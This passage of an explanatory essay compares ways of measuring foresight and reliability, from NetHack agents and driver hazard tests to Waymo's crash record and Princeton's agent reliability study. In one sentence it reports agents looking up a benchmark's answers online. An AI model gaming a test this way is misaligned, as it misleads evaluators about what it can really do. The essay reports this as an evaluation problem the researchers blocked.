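The log made only a modest difference in the first of the five games. Most of the gain came in later games, where the agent could run into dangers that had already killed it, because all five games used the same random seed, the number from which the program generates the dungeon. Learning from a fatal mistake is useful in a game that allows another try, but a company can't try again after its agent wipes its customer records, so the first game is the relevant one for measuring foresight.

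Early scores also predicted later ones poorly. Across 15 series with Kimi, the highest score was 12.6% in the first three games and 37.9% in the fourth and fifth.

Scoring an agent by its best game out of several also hides risk. Suppose one agent scores 10% in each of five games, while another scores 40% once and dies immediately in the other four. The second agent averages only 8%, but a developer who chose by best score would pick it even though it usually dies at once. For risk management, the average and worst scores are more informative than the best one.

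GPT-6 Astra has since won NetHack. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that the model built its own harness and won on its third attempt, on September 21, after 37,140 turns. Kenny believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent. The harness kept notes in files and used code for the tedious parts of play, and the agent could consult the game's source code. The model's best leaderboard score, 20.6%, gave little indication that it could win with a better harness.

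One win in three attempts is weak evidence of how reliably the agent survives. If the attempts were comparable, the 95% confidence interval for the true win rate runs from 1% to 91%. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) describes the wins so far by bots and AI agents, including Astra's, as narrow escapes that relied on lucky dungeons and on characters suited to beginners.

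Their company, Antithesis, sells software-testing tools, and its own program finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80% of dungeons. The program searches through possible courses of play for one that succeeds, so a death along the way wastes only computing time. Its success rate is far higher than any language model has shown in this game, but it is almost useless as a measure of risk management because the search has no reason to avoid dying.

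Win rates in other games also depend heavily on how forgiving the rules are. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models now win more than 90% of runs of that card-based dungeon game at the easiest setting, and at most 20% at the hardest. An agent can also make record progress and still run into a serious hazard. GPT-6 Astra got further than any other AI system in a 141-hour Minecraft test, but Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that it did so after an exploding monster blew it up.

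### Separating foresight from survival

An agent's knowledge of NetHack also complicates the results. The game's dangers are well documented, and a language model has probably read about them. Kenny notes that a model can explain a danger well and then fail to apply the explanation while playing. NetHack therefore mostly tests whether an agent acts on risks it already knows about. That is an important half of anticipatory risk management. The other half is working out what is dangerous, as players must when they meet the monsters for the first time.

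A tester could measure the other half by changing which monsters are poisonous and leaving clues, such as dead animals near the entrance to a region. Half of the regions would contain poisonous monsters and the rest would be harmless. Before entering a region, the agent could put on a ring that protects against poison, but it would then have to leave a healing item behind.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent survives a poisonous region 90% of the time with the ring and 40% without it. In a harmless region it survives 85% of the time with the ring and 95% without it, because it may need the healing item. Three agents each enter 50 regions of both kinds:

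| Agent | Wears ring in poisonous regions | Wears ring in harmless regions | Survives overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wears the ring | 100% | 100% | 87.5% |
| Never wears the ring | 0% | 0% | 67.5% |
| Follows the clues | 100% | 0% | 92.5% |

The agent that always wears the ring survives almost as often as the one that follows the clues, and with 100 regions each, the five-point difference could easily be chance. The difference in when they wear the ring is obvious, and it appears before any monster attacks, so luck in the fighting can't affect it. An agent's explanation of its choice would be weaker evidence, because a model can list poison among twenty other dangers and still leave the ring in its bag.

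The same design would work for a help-desk agent. Rabinovich and colleagues' test of such agents covers only dangers named in a written policy. A tester could add customers whose requests contain a warning sign that no policy mentions, such as a refund to a card the airline has no record of, along with otherwise identical requests without the sign. The score would be how much more often the agent pauses to check when the sign is present. Hazard tests for human drivers also measure what they notice before anything goes wrong, and researchers have compared those scores with the drivers' later crashes.

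## Driving: hazard tests, near misses and crashes

Since November 2002, learner drivers in Great Britain have had to pass a video test of how early they notice hazards on the road. New South Wales and Queensland in Australia have similar tests. Researchers can compare thousands of drivers' test scores with their later crashes. Driverless cars have covered hundreds of millions of miles, which provides plenty of crash data, but there is no comparable set of test scores from thousands of separate drivers.

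### How the video test works

In a hazard perception test, the learner watches clips filmed from a driver's seat and presses a button on spotting a developing hazard, scoring higher for pressing earlier. *Validation of CGI hazard perception clips* (Helman, Weekley and Marino, 2025) defines a developing hazard as an event that will eventually force the car with the camera to take action, such as slowing or steering.

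Helman, Grayson and Parkes (2010), in *How can we produce safer new drivers?*, describe one such scene. A parked car stands ahead, and a cyclist comes round the bend towards the camera. Then a car appears behind the cyclist. To overtake, it will have to move into the camera car's path at about the moment the camera car reaches the parked one. An experienced driver might press as soon as the cyclist appears. A learner who waits until the oncoming car and the camera car are about to meet responds too late, however fast their reactions.

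A button-press test doesn't separate noticing a hazard from judging that it matters. Wu, Sun and Gu (2021), in *Development and validity of a hazard prediction test for Chinese drivers*, suggest that people used to dangerous traffic may see a hazard but not think it worth a press. In their test, the screen goes black just as the hazard begins, and the driver writes down what the hazard is, where it is and what happens next. Experienced drivers averaged 4.65 points out of 6 and novices 3.44. Drivers who scored higher also tended to press sooner on an ordinary reaction-time test, but the correlation was only 0.32 in magnitude, so the two formats seem to measure partly different things.

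Drivers' ratings of their own skill can't replace measurements of it. Mieran, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *The effects of orally ingested Delta-9-Tetrahydrocannabinol on drivers' hazard perception*, tested the hazard perception of 41 medicinal cannabis users with and without the drug. The drivers' ratings of their own performance did not correlate significantly with their scores in either condition.

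The easiest way to check a hazard test is to see whether experienced drivers score higher than beginners. In 2015 the British authorities began replacing the filmed clips with computer-generated ones, and Helman, Weekley and Marino later tried 16 of these on 105 experienced drivers and 73 learners. The experienced group scored 55.6 out of 100 and the learners 48.3, although two clips didn't show the expected pattern. This difference is weaker evidence for the test than a link between scores and crashes would be, but nobody has yet looked for such a link with the new clips. Crashes are rare even among new drivers, so a study of this kind typically needs thousands of people and at least six to twelve months.

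### Do the scores predict crashes?

Four studies have compared hazard scores with crashes after the test:

| Where | Drivers compared | Difference in crash risk |
|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | Failed at least twice vs. passed first time | 83% higher (95% interval 27% to 163%) |
| Queensland | Failed vs. passed | 25% higher (6% to 48%) |
| Great Britain | Highest vs. lowest scorers, all of whom had passed | 15.6% lower (at least 4.5%) |
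| California | Higher vs. lower scores | No relationship |

The New South Wales study followed 20,822 drivers aged 17 to 24. Raftery and Wundersitz (2026), in *Literature Review on Hazard Perception Tests*, consider it the best estimate because both the test results and the crashes came from official records. Men who had failed at least twice had 2.5 times the crash risk of men who passed first time, but women showed no such increase. A single failure didn't distinguish safe drivers from unsafe ones. Repeated failure may also result from something other than poor foresight, such as trouble understanding the instructions.

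The same researchers found that the ordinary on-road driving test also predicted crashes. Drivers who had failed it at least four times had 1.79 times the crash risk of those who passed first time, almost the same ratio as for the hazard test. The researchers examined the two tests separately, so their results don't show whether the hazard test improves a forecast already made from the driving test. This question of incremental validity is the most important one for deciding whether to add a foresight score to an agent's success rate.

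The Queensland figure comes from Horswill, Hill and Wetton (2015), *Can a video-based hazard perception test used for driver licensing predict crash involvement?* They counted only crashes in which the driver's car was moving and the driver wasn't parking or reversing, and they adjusted for age, sex and amount of driving. "Failed" here means missing a pass mark they calculated to best separate drivers who crashed from drivers who didn't, not failing the official test. A mark chosen this way usually works less well on a new group of drivers. The drivers reported their own scores and crashes.

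Suppose 8 in 100 drivers who pass the test crash within a year. If those who fail are 25% more likely to crash, 10 in 100 of them will, and 90 won't. A difference of this size matters to a licensing authority with a million learners, but it barely helps predict whether a particular learner will crash.

In Great Britain, the comparison covered only people who had passed. Helman, Grayson and Parkes report that the highest scorers had 9.4% fewer crashes than the lowest, excluding crashes during low-speed manoeuvres. The difference rose to 15.6% when they counted only crashes for which the driver accepted some blame. This makes sense, because foresight can't help a driver who is hit from behind at a red light.

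In the California study, unlike the others, drivers' scores on a hazard test had no relationship to their crashes. Thomas, Rilea and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluation of the Safety Benefits of the Risk Awareness and Perception Training*, followed 5,251 drivers aged 16 to 18 for a year after they got their licences. The drivers looked at photographs of nine road scenes and clicked where a hazard might appear. The test was short, but the sample was large, and the study should be counted with the others.

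Crash counts are also a noisy measure of how safely somebody drives. In *Visual motion sensitivity and driving performance and safety*, Wood, Black and colleagues (2026) point out that many collisions are never reported to the authorities, and that a crash record doesn't explain why the crash happened. Such noise tends to hide a real link, so the relationship between foresight and safety could be stronger than the table shows.

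Hard braking happens far more often than crashing, which makes it easier to study. In Botzer, Musicant and Mama's *Relationship between hazard-perception-test scores and proportion of hard-braking events* (2019), 33 students took a short hazard test and then drove for six weeks with a phone app that recorded their braking. Those with worse scores braked hard more often. Mieran and colleagues cite a second test, with 30 clips, whose scores also predicted hard braking in everyday driving. But braking hard is sometimes the right thing to do. The app doesn't distinguish between a driver who stopped for a child who ran into the road and one who noticed a queue of traffic too late.

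### What happened when Britain added the test

None of this shows that introducing a hazard test prevents crashes. Showing that requires comparing drivers who had to take the test with drivers who didn't. The Department for Transport's *Cohort II*, a six-year study that began with 42,851 British learners, made this comparison possible because the hazard test happened to be introduced partway through.

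Helman, Grayson and Parkes report the results for the first year of driving. After adjustment for differences between the groups, drivers who had taken the hazard test had 11.3% fewer crashes that didn't involve low-speed manoeuvres, and 17.4% fewer of those for which they accepted some blame. The uncertainty is wide. With 95% confidence, the reductions were at least 0.3% and at least 3%. (Raftery and Wundersitz give 3% as the effect of introducing the test and 4.5% as the difference between high and low scorers. Those figures match the lower bounds, not the central estimates.)

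The learners weren't assigned to the two groups at random. They learned to drive at different times, only about half returned the first questionnaire, and they reported their own crashes. Something else that changed between 2001 and 2005 could account for part of the difference.

Even if the effect is real, it may not come from the test's ability to identify dangerous drivers. Kroll, Mackenzie and colleagues, in *Creating a hazard-based training and assessment tool for emergency response drivers*, mention two explanations. The test may keep the worst drivers off the road, or it may prompt instructors to teach hazard perception. Practice was common, as 96% of candidates used some kind of preparation material. Raftery and Wundersitz favour a third explanation, that failing delays the start of unsupervised driving. If practice helped, the test could have prevented crashes even if its scores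 did not predict them. A test could also predict crashes very well but prevent none if weak drivers retook it until they passed.

Trials of hazard training test more directly whether raising the score makes people safer. In California, Thomas and colleagues gave some new drivers the training and others only the initial test, alternating between the two each week. The trained drivers found 2.0 of the nine hazards before training and 6.8 afterwards. Over the next year, the trained and untrained groups didn't differ overall in crashes. Trained men crashed 23.7% less than untrained men, while trained women crashed 10.7% more than untrained women, though the difference among women could be chance. Because the reduction appeared only in men, it is somewhat doubtful until another trial repeats it.

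*Driver2020*, a British trial by Weekley, Helman and colleagues (2024), offered online hazard training to randomly chosen learners and compared 769 of them with 925 who got no offer. The two groups reported almost the same number of collisions in their first year. However, many of the learners offered the training never did it, and the pandemic disrupted their lessons and driving, so the trial mostly shows that offering the course achieved little. In a third trial, described by Raftery and Wundersitz, new drivers who took a six-week online course later braked heavily less often and spent less time speeding than untrained drivers. That trial didn't measure crashes.

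Practice greatly raises hazard test scores, but there is little evidence that it reduces crashes. The same problem may occur with agents, as Singh and colleagues found when they rewarded a model for diagnosing. A foresight score is most informative about agents whose developers haven't trained them on the test.

### Why a clean record says little about rare harm

The drivers in these studies crashed often enough for researchers to compare groups. Fatal crashes are much rarer, so even a long run without one is weak evidence that the risk is low.

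Suppose a driver has probability $p$ of crashing on any trip, and the trips are independent. The probability of $n$ trips without a crash is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value that makes a clean record only 5% likely:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

According to the statistical rule of three, the true crash rate could still be 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 trips without a crash. A driver who crashes on average once in 5,000 trips has a 14% chance of completing 10,000 without a crash, and would then have the same record as a driver who crashes once in a million.

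Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, applied this to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, the cars would have to drive

$$n = \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about twelve and a half years. If one death occurred along the way, the requirement would rise to about 435 million miles. And this shows only that the cars are no worse than people. To estimate their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles.

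Injury rates take fewer miles to test than death rates, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths. At the rate RAND used, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough.

The formula assumes that every mile is a draw from the same distribution. This fails for a driverless car, partly because its software changes. If a company drives 275 million miles with a dozen successive versions, the latest may have only 20 million miles behind it, and the rule of three then gives an upper bound of 15 deaths per 100 million miles, about 14 times the human rate. The earlier miles still provide some evidence, since most of the code carries over, but nobody can say exactly how much they should count. The roads also change, as the booking agent's website did, when the company expands from dry, well-mapped cities to freeways and snow.

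The third failure is a lack of independence between cars running the same software. A thousand of these cars may all make the same mistake at a confusing junction, whereas a thousand human drivers would each decide separately. A thousand miles of the software's experience with that junction can therefore provide little more evidence than one mile.

### Near misses as early indicators

With serious crashes so rare, safety engineers look for events that happen more often and might forecast them. A near miss is an encounter in which somebody has to brake or swerve sharply to avoid a collision. One common way to find near misses in sensor data is time to collision, the number of seconds until two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed speed or direction:

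$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

If a car travelling at 20 metres per second is 30 metres behind a truck travelling at 10, the time to collision is 3 seconds. An engineer might count every encounter in which this time drops below 1.5 seconds.

This measure rewards foresight, because a driver who slows down on seeing the cyclist never reaches a time to collision as low as 1.5 seconds. But it misses some dangers. A car 5 metres behind another at the same speed has an infinite time to collision, yet will hit the car in front if that car brakes hard.

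The classic data on whether near misses forecast crashes come from a study that put cameras and sensors in about 100 ordinary American cars for a year and recorded some 70 crashes and 760 near crashes. In *Near Crashes as Crash Surrogate for Naturalistic Driving Studies*, Guo, Klauer and colleagues (2010) found a strong relationship between how often the two occurred. Using near crashes as well as crashes made their estimates of risk much more precise, but also biased them, tending to understate how much a given factor increased the risk of a crash. Both kinds of event were recorded over the same period, so the results show an association among human drivers, not that near crashes forecast later crashes.

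For driverless cars, the ratio of near misses to crashes might change from one version of the software to the next. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fleet has 1,000 near misses a year and that 1 in 100 ends in a crash, which makes 10 crashes. If an update cuts the near misses to 500 and the ratio holds, there will be 5 crashes. But the update may have removed the encounters that the car was already handling by stopping late, and left those in which it doesn't detect the danger. If 1 in 25 of these ends in a crash, the fleet will have 20 crashes, twice as many as before.

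Disengagements are a cruder indicator. A disengagement is a moment during testing when the software gives up control or the human safety driver takes over. Companies testing in California have to report theirs every year, and journalists used to rank the companies by miles per disengagement. The ranking was never very meaningful, because a company can improve its figure by testing on easy roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait longer before stepping in, which would make the tests more dangerous. The indicator is also unavailable for cars that run without a safety driver.

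Miles per disengagement can be a badly misleading measure of safety. For 2022, the robotaxi company Cruise reported many more miles per disengagement than its rival Waymo, so anyone using that measure to choose the safer company would have chosen Cruise. In October 2023, another car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the company's permits that month. Two companies are too few to establish a correlation between disengagements and safety.

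### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now has enough miles to compare crashes directly. The company analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*, November 2026).

Waymo researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in an earlier paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. They calculated Waymo's crash rate by dividing the number of crashes by the miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They took the human rate from police records for the same areas, gave more weight to the places where Waymo drives most, and adjusted for unreported injury crashes. They counted crashes regardless of who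 was to blame. Both rates covered ordinary streets but not freeways.

Waymo has an interest in the result because it sells the rides and needs regulators' permission to expand, and its own employees chose the benchmark. But outsiders can redo the calculations, because American companies must report driverless crashes to the federal government and Waymo publishes its data.

The human benchmark is probably the least reliable number, because it depends on estimates of unreported crashes. But even if it were twice the true human rate, Waymo's cars would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. It would have to be more than five times the true rate for the advantage to disappear. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the places where they have been driving.

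The evidence on deaths is much weaker. At the rate in RAND's calculation, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles, so even a record with no deaths over that distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles needed. The software also changed over the several years in which those 270 million miles were driven.

### The closed freeway

On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating in cities, where it provides more than half a million rides a week. These details come from the same Fortune report as the 82% figure.

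The two are compatible, because a car can have an excellent average over all miles and still handle rare situations badly. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles, and a driverless fleet has 0.18. Suppose also that one mile in a thousand contains an unusual scene, such as a closure, and that the fleet is twenty times as dangerous there as a human driver. Those scenes add only 0.02 crashes per million miles to the average, so the fleet could have the same 82% advantage with or without this weakness.

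The weakness wouldn't appear in the crash record, since there were no crashes. Time to collision might not have picked it up either, if the closed lanes were empty when the cars drove in. Driving in was still dangerous, because road crews work in closures expecting no traffic, and police in a patrol car hold vehicles back for a reason. A human driver can usually work this out without having seen that particular closure before. The scene combines familiar things (cones, lanes, police cars) in a way that changes what the driver should do. Amos-Binks and colleagues propose generating rare scenes of this kind for tests.

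The crash average is therefore much more useful to a passenger judging the risk of the next city ride than to a regulator judging the risk at the next closure. The passenger's ride will mostly resemble those in the 270 million miles. The regulator needs to know how the cars behave in unusual scenes, and the relevant sample is the number of closures they have encountered, not the number of miles. If they had passed 30 different closures without trouble, the rule of three would still allow a failure rate of 10%.

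A hazard test for the cars could use matched pairs of simulated road closures, one with a patrol car holding back traffic and one with a patrol car parked on the shoulder. A car would score well if it slowed early in the first scene and didn't stop needlessly in the second. Checking whether this score predicts anything would be harder than it was for people, because the 20,822 drivers in New South Wales differed in ability, but all Waymo cars running the same software count as one driver for this purpose. Researchers would have to compare successive versions of the software, or the few companies with large fleets, and count how often the cars in each group later entered real closures.

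## A reliability profile alongside the success rate

A learner driver who retakes a test has had practice since the last attempt. An AI agent can take the same test five times in one afternoon with no memory of the earlier attempts, which lets researchers measure how much its behaviour varies as well as how often it succeeds. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, scored agents on twelve metrics of this kind. The researchers, all at Princeton University, group the metrics into four dimensions that they found in the safety standards of several industries:

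| Dimension | Example from engineering | Metrics for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Flight-critical software must run the same way every time | Outcomes, kinds of action, order of actions, use of resources |
| Robustness | Aircraft sensors must work in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration | Success with tool faults, altered formats, rephrased instructions |
| Predictability | Nuclear regulators model thousands of ways a reactor can fail | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score |
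| Safety | Aviation aims for at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours | Compliance with rules, severity of harm |

Engineers usually define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a set time under set conditions. To calculate it, they need to know what counts as a failure, how often each situation will arise and which conditions are allowed. Rabanser and colleagues think none of these is settled for AI agents, which may encounter web pages and tools that nobody listed when designing them. They therefore measure the qualities engineers look for in a reliable system, and leave estimating the probability of failure in use for later.

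The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. The other benchmark simulates an airline help desk, and they used only 26 of its 50 tasks because the rest contained errors. Each agent attempted every task five times under normal conditions. The researchers also tested the agents with rephrased instructions, altered data formats and faulty tools.

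The test software came from *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), who had read agents' logs and found some agents looking up a benchmark's answers online. For the final version of the reliability study, the Princeton team blocked the main websites that host GAIA's answers.

### Five attempts at the same task

Suppose a test has $n$ tasks, and the agent succeeds in a share $p_1$ of its runs at the first task, $p_2$ at the second, and so on. Outcome consistency is

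$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{(2p_1 - 1)^2 + (2p_2 - 1)^2 + \dots + (2p_n - 1)^2}{n}$$

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if the split is four to one, and 0.04 if three to two. Suppose one agent always completes the same six tasks out of ten and always fails the other four, while a second completes each of the ten in three runs out of five. Both have a success rate of 60%, but the first scores 1 for consistency and the second 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the six tasks it can do, but it would have to check every result from the second.

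The consistency score means little without the success rate, because an agent that fails every time counts as consistent. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, a public table of the results, the least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen agents. With only five runs per task, luck can also raise the score. An agent whose every result is a coin flip would average 0.2 instead of 0, because some tasks would come out four to one or unanimous by chance.

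Two simpler measures of repeated runs are pass@k, the share of tasks an agent completes at least once in $k$ attempts, and pass^k, the share it completes in all $k$. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), an agent attempted 107 planning and optimisation problems three times each. It solved 47 (44%) at least once but only 14 (13%) every time. Pass@k matters to a company that can check the results and try again, while pass^k matters to one whose agent issues refunds unattended.

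Outcome consistency on the tracker ranges from 0.55 to 0.87, which Rabanser and colleagues consider low for all the models. Their preprint reported lower values because an error in the formula gave zero to every task whose runs didn't all have the same result. Agents chose similar kinds of action from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve a task. The researchers turned off random sampling where they could, but this isn't possible with reasoning models, so some of the differences between models may come from these sampling settings.

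Consistency often goes with success. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents were right 90.2% of the time in conditions where they mostly repeated the same sequence of tools, and 61.2% where they didn't. On hard tasks the relationship can reverse. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) reports that in 52 of the 61 cases where a model behaved consistently on a hard question, the answer was wrong. An agent in an unfamiliar situation may well repeat the same mistake every time.

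### Why the robustness scores were so high

Environment robustness is the success rate in an altered environment divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1:

$$R_{\text{env}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{Acc}_{\text{normal}}},\ 1\right)$$

If an agent completes 80% of tasks normally and 76% after the change, it scores 0.95 (76/80). The adaptation gap is the difference between the same two rates, here 4 percentage points. The agents on the tracker score between 0.82 and 1.00, and most are above 0.9.

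By the same formula, the average success rates that Singh and colleagues measured on their ET-eval computer tasks give only 0.63. The results probably differ mainly because Singh and colleagues chose changes that made a working solution fail, while Rabanser and colleagues chose changes that preserve meaning. In the airline tasks, a departure time of 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM, and a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber". A language model that reads the field's name can carry on as before, so for most of these agents the change isn't a novelty. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their changes cover only a small part of what can change in use, and want benchmarks that generate larger shifts, such as new versions of a tool.

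The fault test was also mild. The researchers describe injecting faults into tool calls with a probability of 0.2, but their pseudocode then retries each faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The share of calls that return a fault to the agent is therefore

$$0.2 \times 0.7 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.021$$

or about 2%. If an agent makes 20 calls, there is a 65% chance that it never meets a fault. About nine in ten faults are explicit errors, such as a timeout, and none returns complete but wrong data, which Zhu, Ma and colleagues found much harder for agents to handle.

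Rephrased instructions made a bigger difference, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, rewrote each task the way a hurried person might type it, with abbreviations and typos. Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents handle technical failures well but have trouble with changes in wording. But faults rarely reached the agent, so the difference may come more from the two tests than from the agents. The rewritten tasks also weren't always equivalent to the originals. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and one of its paraphrases names Paris directly.

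### An agent's confidence in its own work

After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100, that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is the chance that the agent reported higher confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so random guessing gives 0.5. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help anyone find the failures.

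The Brier score combines the two. If $c_i$ is the agent's confidence in task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this version of the score for $n$ tasks is

$$P_{\text{Brier}} = 1 - \frac{(c_1 - y_1)^2 + \dots + (c_n - y_n)^2}{n}$$

Suppose an agent succeeds at one task and fails at another. It scores $1 - (0.01 + 0.81)/2 = 0.59$ if it reported 90% confidence of success on both, and $1 - (0.01 + 0.09)/2 = 0.95$ if it reported 90% on the task it completed and 30% on the one it failed.

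Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's. Discrimination improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. Discrimination scores on the tracker range from 0.54 to 0.75.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 harder programming tasks from real software projects. A second copy of each model reviewed the first copy's solution and estimated its chance of success. The GPT-5.2-Codex reviewers' estimates averaged 73%, when the true success rate was 35%. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 77% and 22%. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced its overconfidence by up to 15 points. For example, one reviewer gave an 85% chance to a plausible one-line fix that failed. A reviewer told to look for bugs found that another part of the program would still leave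 out the new field, and estimated 25%. But for the GPT model, the instruction lowered confidence in good and bad solutions about equally, so it didn't help to tell them apart.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also finds that agents are overconfident, and recommends using their confidence to rank tasks rather than treating it as a probability. For example, a company could have people check the half of the bookings its agent is least confident about.

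### Knowing about a risk and acting on it

An agent can report its doubts accurately and then go ahead anyway. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this with questions that a model could answer or skip. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one cost $\lambda$ points, and skipping scored 0. A model with confidence $c$ should answer only if

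$$c - (1-c)\lambda \geq 0, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad c \geq \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

With a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%. The models were told the penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100, but almost never skipped a question even when the penalty was high. GPT-5-mini's average confidence on a set of very hard questions was 67%, and at that confidence an answer with a penalty of 10 loses 2.6 points on average. If GPT-5-mini had answered only when its stated confidence was above the threshold, its average score, adjusted for the size of the penalty, would have risen from –0.54 to –0.09. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

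Other experiments found a closer link between models' confidence and their decisions. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' decisions roughly matched their estimates of their chances of success, but those estimates were too high. After some failures, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and roughly broke even. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted which questions each of four models declined. These results are compatible with Wang and colleagues' if confidence influences which tasks a model declines but the stakes have little effect on how many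 it declines. None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026.

Predictability is only part of anticipatory risk management. Rabanser and colleagues ask the agent how confident it is after it has finished the task, by which time a booking agent has already paid for the ticket. Confidence in success also doesn't measure how much harm a failure would do. An agent may be 99% sure that it is deleting the right folder, but whether it should go ahead depends on what it would destroy if it were wrong.

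Suppose two booking agents are each 60% sure that they have found the right fare. One buys the ticket and the other asks the customer first. If both fares turn out to be right, the agents get the same Brier score. A company's usual metrics may even favour the first agent because, as *Designing for Doubt* (2026) points out, an agent that asks questions looks less efficient whether or not the questions were warranted. The 2019 anticipatory score, though flawed, did give credit for precautions.

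### Mild and severe violations

The safety metrics come closer to measuring risk. GPT-4o read the record of each run and looked for broken rules, such as skipping an identity check or refunding the wrong amount. It also rated the severity of any errors. Compliance, $S_{\text{comp}}$, is the share of runs without a violation. For runs with one, the worst violation gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and $S_{\text{harm}}$ is 1 minus the average weight. The safety score is

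$$R_{\text{saf}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

or 1 minus the frequency of violations times their average severity. This weighting is what the breach counts by Cao and colleagues lacked. But agents with very different risks can get the same score:

| Agent | Runs with a violation | Weight | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1 (severe) | 1 – 0.02 × 1 = 0.98 |
| B | 8% | 0.25 (mild) | 1 – 0.08 × 0.25 = 0.98 |

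The formula treats one severe violation as equal to four mild ones. If a mild violation costs the airline $10 and a severe one $5,000, Agent A loses $10,000 in a hundred runs and Agent B loses $80. Weights proportional to actual losses would distinguish the two agents. The middle weights are also debatable, since GPT-4o's instructions put an exposure of personal data at 6 to 8 out of 10, which gives it half the weight of data loss.

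Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters. Suppose an agent scores 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, behaves safely in 99% of runs and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. Including its safety score of 0.99 in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to 0.85. The researchers treat safety as a separate requirement that an agent must meet regardless of its other scores.

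Recent models broke fewer rules, and most violations were mild or moderate. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violations on the airline tasks. The test is too small to tell us much about rare, severe violations, since 26 tasks with five runs each make only 130 runs. Even if none of those runs had a severe violation, the rate could still be as high as 2.3% by the rule of three, and repeated runs of the same task aren't fully independent. People haven't yet validated GPT-4o's safety judgments.

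### Would a more capable agent be reliable anyway?

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues found that it rose only slightly over 24 months of new models, while success rates rose a lot. The airline tasks showed moderate gains and GAIA almost none.

A point of reliability isn't the same unit as a point of success, however, so their growth can be compared only loosely. Robustness makes up a third of the overall score and had little room to improve, since it averages 0.93 on the tracker and even the least accurate agent scores 0.92. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that slower progress isn't necessarily slow. A straight line through their results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they don't expect this because they think going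 from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

Until agents always succeed, two agents with the same success rate can fail in very different ways. An agent that always succeeds is perfectly consistent, and it is perfectly calibrated if it always reports full confidence. Rabanser and colleagues argue that agents are far from this limit on realistic tasks, and that the tasks keep getting harder because researchers make them so. In the blog post, they estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stopped mattering.

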